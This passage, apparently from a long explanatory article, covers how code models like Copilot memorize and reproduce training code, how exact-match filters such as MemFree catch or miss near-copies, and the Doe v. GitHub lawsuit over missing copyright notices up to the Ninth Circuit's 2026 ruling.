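At the 1% rate the researchers used, this comes to about 9.6 bits per run. They saved more space by leaving out runs that seldom occur, since models mostly memorize repeated text. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes with every run included. One processor core performed 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds, and an output of 50 tokens needed 42 lookups on average, which would take roughly 0.2 milliseconds. A Bloom filter would thus fit easily within GitHub's time limit for blocking. It could not support code referencing by itself, because it does not record where a match came from.

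GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 test passages word for word without MemFree and four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data to be on the filter's list. The outputs also became less similar to the originals on average, so the filter did more than force trivial edits.

Some near-verbatim copies still got past the filter. The model would replace "and" with "&", misspell a word or change the punctuation, then continue the memorized text. Changing one token in ten is enough to get past the filter and leaves 90% of the passage intact. Many of the remaining copies were lists of numbers.

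### Near-verbatim extraction in 2026

Newer research gives a better idea of how much an exact comparison misses, though not for code. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) mainly tested OLMo 2 models on Wikipedia articles and Llama 2 models on *The Great Gatsby*. These are general language models, not specialized code models, and the researchers did not test Copilot.

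Cooper and colleagues ran the prefix-suffix test with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, but accepted any continuation within five insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. They counted a passage as extractable if the total probability of all acceptable continuations was at least one in 1,000. There are too many of these to add up one by one, since even two substitutions allow more than a trillion variants. So they kept the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and added up the probabilities of the acceptable continuations among the final results. This method can miss some copies, so it may underestimate the total probability but never overestimates it.

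For the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages were extractable as exact or near copies, and 1.42% as exact copies. An exact test would therefore miss about 45% of the extractable passages. For Llama 2, the number of *Gatsby* passages extractable only as near copies rose from 76 at 7 billion parameters to 1,606 at 70 billion. Exact extraction grew almost as fast, so the share an exact test would miss rose only from 32% to 37%.

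Copilot's filter would probably miss a different share. Many of the changes in *Gatsby* were to the spacing around punctuation, which shouldn't hide a match from GitHub's filter because it removes whitespace. A model also has less freedom to vary code than prose, because a misspelled command can stop a program from working. But it can rename a variable throughout a function or rewrite the comments without changing what the code does. Measuring how much Copilot's filter misses would require a similar test on code, using GitHub's actual matching rules.

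### The case for exact matching and for references

A filter that misses near copies can still be worth having. Exact matching takes little compute, and a run of 150 identical characters is unlikely to be a coincidence unless the code is standard. Ippolito and colleagues themselves call exact definitions useful for finding "obvious and undeniable memorization". They warn that a looser similarity threshold could produce many false alarms, and that no list of the ways copied text can be altered would be complete.

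Strict filters already produce false alarms. In a set of summaries of US legislation, 89% of the reference texts contained at least one ten-token run that MemFree would have blocked, including parts of the official names of laws. Code has many similar stock passages, such as licence headers and the standard React line. GitHub could probably catch the "#" and French versions of the Quake function by ignoring comment symbols and variable names. But many independently written loops would then match each other too, and a blocking filter would withhold useful suggestions without explanation.

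References make such mistakes less harmful, which is the best part of GitHub's argument for them. A programmer who sees a match can dismiss it as routine, credit the original project or use that project's library instead of copying from it. Blocking removes those choices along with the suggestion, but it is still the better setting for a company whose programmers will not read the log or work through dozens of repositories with conflicting licences.

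Neither setting reliably catches near copies, whose legal status is disputed in *Doe v. GitHub*. Code referencing uses the same kind of search as blocking, so if a small change keeps that search from matching a copied function, Copilot shows the function without a reference.

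## Doe v. GitHub: the lawsuit over output without attribution

In November 2022, four anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed class of GitHub users. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, and they objected that Copilot could reproduce it without the author's name, the copyright notice or the licence. A fifth programmer joined in 2023, and court papers call the five Doe 1 to Doe 5.

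The programmers sued mainly for breach of contract and violation of section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. They did not sue for copyright infringement, the usual claim against someone who copies code without permission.

### What section 1202(b) forbids

Section 1202 protects copyright management information (CMI), which includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, and the terms for using it. In a source file, CMI is usually in a comment at the top. Section 1202(b)(1) forbids intentionally removing or altering CMI without permission. Section 1202(b)(3) forbids distributing copies of a work knowing that CMI was removed or altered. Both also require the person to know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will help or hide copyright infringement.

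The DMCA offered the programmers more than an infringement claim would have. As OpenAI (2025) noted in its appeal brief, copyright owners who sue for infringement must have registered the work to get statutory damages (sums set by law, with no need to prove a loss). Section 1202 has no such condition. Its damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, while those for infringement go up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. One file that Copilot copied for many users could therefore count as many violations under Section 1202. The programmers first asked for $9 billion, equal to 3.6 million violations at the minimum rate. An infringement claim would also have let the companies plead fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

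### Examples made from the programmers' own code

The first complaint gave no example of Copilot reproducing the plaintiffs' code, so in May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar ruled that they had not alleged an injury to themselves and lacked standing to seek damages. He let them seek an injunction because they faced a substantial risk that Copilot would output their code in future. Tigar dismissed most of the other claims, including fraud, negligence and privacy violations, but kept the contract claims and the two under section 1202(b). At that stage he thought it reasonable to infer that the companies had designed their programs to remove CMI.

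The programmers then prompted Copilot with their own code and added the results to their complaint. The public version of the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) blacks out the code itself, but Tigar's summary shows what they alleged:

- Doe 1 had published code under the MIT licence. Copilot's suggestion contained details that, according to the complaint, appeared in no other source file on GitHub.
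- Doe 2 had used version 3 of the GPL. Given the first few lines of a function, including its name, Copilot produced the rest with a few "cosmetic" differences in wording.
- Doe 5 had two examples. In one, the prompt contained a complete software test and the name of the next, and Copilot completed the second test with what the complaint called a verbatim copy.

Doe 3 and Doe 4 had no examples of Copilot reproducing their code. If Doe 1 was right, Copilot had reproduced code found in only one file, unlike any of the 41 recitations in GitHub's own count. But Ziegler counted suggestions made during ordinary work, while Doe 1 was deliberately trying to get Copilot to reproduce a particular file.

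OpenAI's main answer was that no ordinary user would type the prompts in the complaint. All four examples in the final complaint began with at least one exact line of existing open-source code, and one began with 22 consecutive lines. Someone who can type 22 lines of a file presumably already has the file and its licence notice. OpenAI also objected that the output in all four examples only resembled the original code.

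Tigar rejected the first objection as it applied to standing. He compared the programmers to testers in discrimination cases, who can sue over an injury even if they went looking for it. Whether anyone else would want to copy the code might affect the amount of damages, but not the programmers' right to seek them.

Like the prefix-suffix test, the examples suggest that the model had stored the code, but they don't show how often other users would receive it. To estimate this, the programmers' lawyers, Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues (2025), cited GitHub's statement that about 1% of suggestions may contain a long match with the training data. They calculated in the *Appellants' Opening Brief* that this meant at least tens of thousands of violations. They also mentioned Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who had reported that Copilot output large chunks of his code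 without attribution.

The 1% figure doesn't help much. It covers everyone's code and says nothing about the files of five particular people, as OpenAI replied.

The programmers also cited research showing that larger models memorize more, and that models memorize more when passages are repeated in the training data. Saveri and colleagues misdescribed another finding when they said that memorization rises with the overall volume of user prompts. *Quantifying memorization across neural language models*, the paper they were quoting, found that it rises with the length of the prompt, which supports OpenAI's point about the 22 lines.

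Finally, the plaintiffs argued that GitHub would probably not have built the public-code filter unless it knew that Copilot output exact copies, and that it still let users turn blocking off. OpenAI answered that a filter makes copying less likely. Both points are fair, but neither helps decide whether anyone removed copyright management information (CMI).

### Dismissal for lack of an identical copy

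On 3 January 2024 Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims, with permission to amend. He accepted the companies' argument that the section applies only when someone removes CMI from an identical copy of a work. The programmers had written in their complaint that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but that "even more often it is a modification", and had described their examples as variations or functional equivalents. Tigar called this a fundamental defect in their theory.

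Doe 5's test does not fit that description, since the programmers had called it a verbatim copy. In his order for the Northern District of California, Tigar gave no reason for setting it aside. He may have considered one test too small a part of the copyrighted file, but a court taking that view would need to decide how much of a work a copy must contain.

In the same order, Tigar dismissed state-law claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and interference with business relations. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect essentially the same rights, and the judge found that these claims were really about copying.

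In their second amended complaint, the programmers added allegations about the memorization research and the filter. They also dropped their demand for DMCA damages and asked only for an injunction requiring Copilot to include CMI with its output. OpenAI objected that a model would then have to compare each output with all existing works online and reproduce the licence of every similar one. GitHub's code referencing feature shows that a more limited search is practical.

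On 24 June 2024, Judge Tigar dismissed the DMCA claims for good. According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, he noted that the programmers had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work".

Other federal courts were split on whether section 1202(b) requires identical copies. Judges in Arizona, Texas and Washington, D.C. had held that it does not, while the judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case about image generators, adopted Tigar's requirement, as LexBlog reported. Because of this conflict, Tigar certified the question on 27 September 2024, which allowed a party to appeal that point before the rest of the case ended. He also paused the trial proceedings, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted the appeal that December.

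### From "identical" to "remove"

The programmers had strong arguments against Tigar's rule. Section 1202(b) does not contain the word "identical", although Congress used "identical copy" elsewhere in the DMCA. Under the rule, someone could download a program, delete the author's name, change one line and escape liability. Under copyright law, plagiarists have long been unable to escape liability through such trivial changes, and Saveri and colleagues saw no reason Congress would have allowed it here.

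OpenAI defended identicality mainly as a rule of thumb rather than a literal requirement. It argued that someone who strips the CMI from a file normally leaves the rest unchanged, while someone who writes a new work resembling an old one usually produces something different and hasn't removed anything. OpenAI compared the first case to removing a grandchild from a will and the second to a niece who was never in it.

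It also cited *Falkner v. General Motors*, a 2018 decision about a mural that covered two walls of a parking garage and was signed on only one. A photographer took a picture of a Cadillac in front of the unsigned wall, and General Motors used the photo in an Instagram advertisement. The court held that the photographer had left the signature out of the picture but had not removed it from the mural.

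The programmers replied that OpenAI had changed its argument on appeal, and that how the CMI had disappeared was a question of fact for a later stage of the case. They also argued that even if the law required identical copies, the companies had made exact copies of the programmers' files, stripped out the CMI and trained the models on the result. The parties called this the input theory, and the claim about Copilot's suggestions the output theory.

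The input theory fitted poorly with the programmers' earlier statements. Their lawyer had told Tigar that the models "ingested all of the code" including the licences, and the judge had later remarked that the case was not about training. In GitHub's own study, Copilot suggested the text of the GPL at the top of an empty file, which is also evidence that licences were not thoroughly stripped from the training data, at least for the first model. Saveri and colleagues acknowledged that early versions of Copilot often output licence text along with code, and alleged that the companies then changed their systems to stop it. They admitted that they did not know how. The companies might have cleaned the training data, or designed the models to leave the notices out.

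At the hearing on 11 February 2026, the judges asked where the law should draw the line, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026). The legal news service MLex described the panel as sceptical of the programmers' case.

### The ruling of 16 September 2026

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, but not simply by adopting Tigar's rule. Judge Eric Miller wrote the opinion for the three-judge panel.

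The programmers won on standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. They did not have to prove that risk at this stage. No court has yet found that Copilot copied their work unlawfully.

The programmers lost on the output theory. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held that Copilot does not "remove or alter" copyright management information (CMI), because it creates new works that never contained any. The judge relied on the programmers' own description of Copilot as a model that uses statistical patterns to find the most likely completion of a prompt.

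The court refused to consider the input theory because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The court did not decide whether stripping CMI from training data is lawful, so other plaintiffs can still bring such a claim. They would need evidence that a company had stripped CMI and had reason to know that doing so would help or hide infringement. The second part could be difficult to prove if training on the code was fair use.

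The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported the companies, quoted the court's test in its publication *Doe v. Github* (2026). Plaintiffs must allege that defendants removed or altered CMI "from copies of existing protected works". Alleging that a similar or derivative work lacks CMI isn't enough without facts showing that someone removed it. This test and a strict identical-copy rule can give different results, as the table shows. Any violation would also depend on what the person knew.

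| Conduct | Strict identical-copy rule | Ninth Circuit's test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone downloads a file, deletes the licence notice and renames a variable | No violation | Possible violation |
| Someone writes a similar program and leaves out the original author's name | No violation | No violation |
| Copilot generates an exact copy of a whole program without its notice | Possible violation | Probably no violation |
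| A company deletes notices from otherwise unchanged files before training | Possible violation | Possible violation, but the court did not decide |

The first row closes the loophole that the programmers had warned about. The third is worse for them than Tigar's rule, under which they could have hoped to revive the claim by finding a perfect copy. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, even a claim based on a perfect copy would probably fail if Copilot had generated the copy in the way they described.

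CCIA acknowledges that close similarity between two works may still help to show that someone removed CMI. In *Friedman v. Live Nation*, an earlier Ninth Circuit case, a company had used exact copies of photographs that elsewhere carried CMI, and the court drew a "compelling inference" that someone had removed it. A person who has an exact copy of a photograph almost certainly started from the photograph. But the programmers themselves gave another explanation for Copilot's output, that the model generated the code from patterns learned in training, so more examples of similar output would add little evidence of removal.

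Memorization complicates the idea that a model's output is a new work. OpenAI's brief repeated Chen and colleagues' mistaken contrast between "predictive weightings" and retained code. One could argue instead that the weights contain a copy of any code the model has memorized, and that the output is a copy of that copy. The programmers would still have to show that someone had removed the notice. A model that memorizes a function in the middle of a file can output it without the notice at the top because the notice is not a likely continuation of the prompt. This is closer to copying an unsigned part of a work than to removing a name from it.

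### Publishers, technology companies and digital rights groups

The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations filed a brief in support of the programmers, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page about the appeal on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The case mattered to their members because another judge in the same district, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), had rejected a claim that ChatGPT distributed derivative versions of authors' books without their copyright management information (CMI). The programmers' side argues that attribution loses its protection if a copier can avoid the law through small changes, which a model makes without effort.

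On the other side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Public Knowledge warned against creating a general right to attribution. EFF's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomed the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, argued that a duty to add CMI to any similar new work would burden individual users and online services as well as AI companies. OpenAI argued that almost every infringement claim, and even claims over works that infringe nothing, could then become a DMCA claim with its own statutory damages.

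EFF and CCIA have the better argument on the wording of the statute, because "remove" is an odd word for failing to add something, and Congress could have required attribution. But the result leaves open-source authors with little protection in practice. Many of them ask only for credit, and a model can now omit it without violating section 1202(b), even when the code is nearly the same as theirs. They can still sue for infringement, but that involves the registration requirement and a fair use defence.

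The programmers had not claimed infringement, and the court declined to consider their theory about training, so CCIA's headline that the court "saves AI Training" overstates the ruling. CCIA itself adds that the ruling is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code.

Other AI companies can use the decision. Anthropic cited it the day after the ruling in a lawsuit by music publishers over song lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). Those publishers also claim direct infringement, so a win for Anthropic on the DMCA would not end their case.

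### The two contract claims

Under the ordinary rules, the programmers had until 30 September 2026 to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing. It is unclear whether they did. If not, they have until 15 December to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

Two claims for breach of contract survive in Tigar's court, where they had been on hold during the appeal. One is that the companies broke the open-source licences, which Tigar refused to dismiss in May 2023. This claim does not depend on the meaning of "remove", because the licences require anyone who redistributes the code to include the notice. OpenAI has indicated one defence, that the licences restrict only acts that would otherwise violate copyright law. If Tigar agrees, the programmers will have to argue about infringement after all, and probably about fair use.

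The plaintiffs would also need to show which act broke the licences. When Judge Tigar asked whether training the model did, their lawyer answered, "Perhaps it doesn't." The remaining possibility is Copilot's output, and their evidence for that is still the handful of examples they produced themselves.

In the other claim, the programmers say GitHub promised in its terms of service not to sell its users' code. The claim depends on whether charging for Copilot, a tool trained on that code, counts as selling the code.
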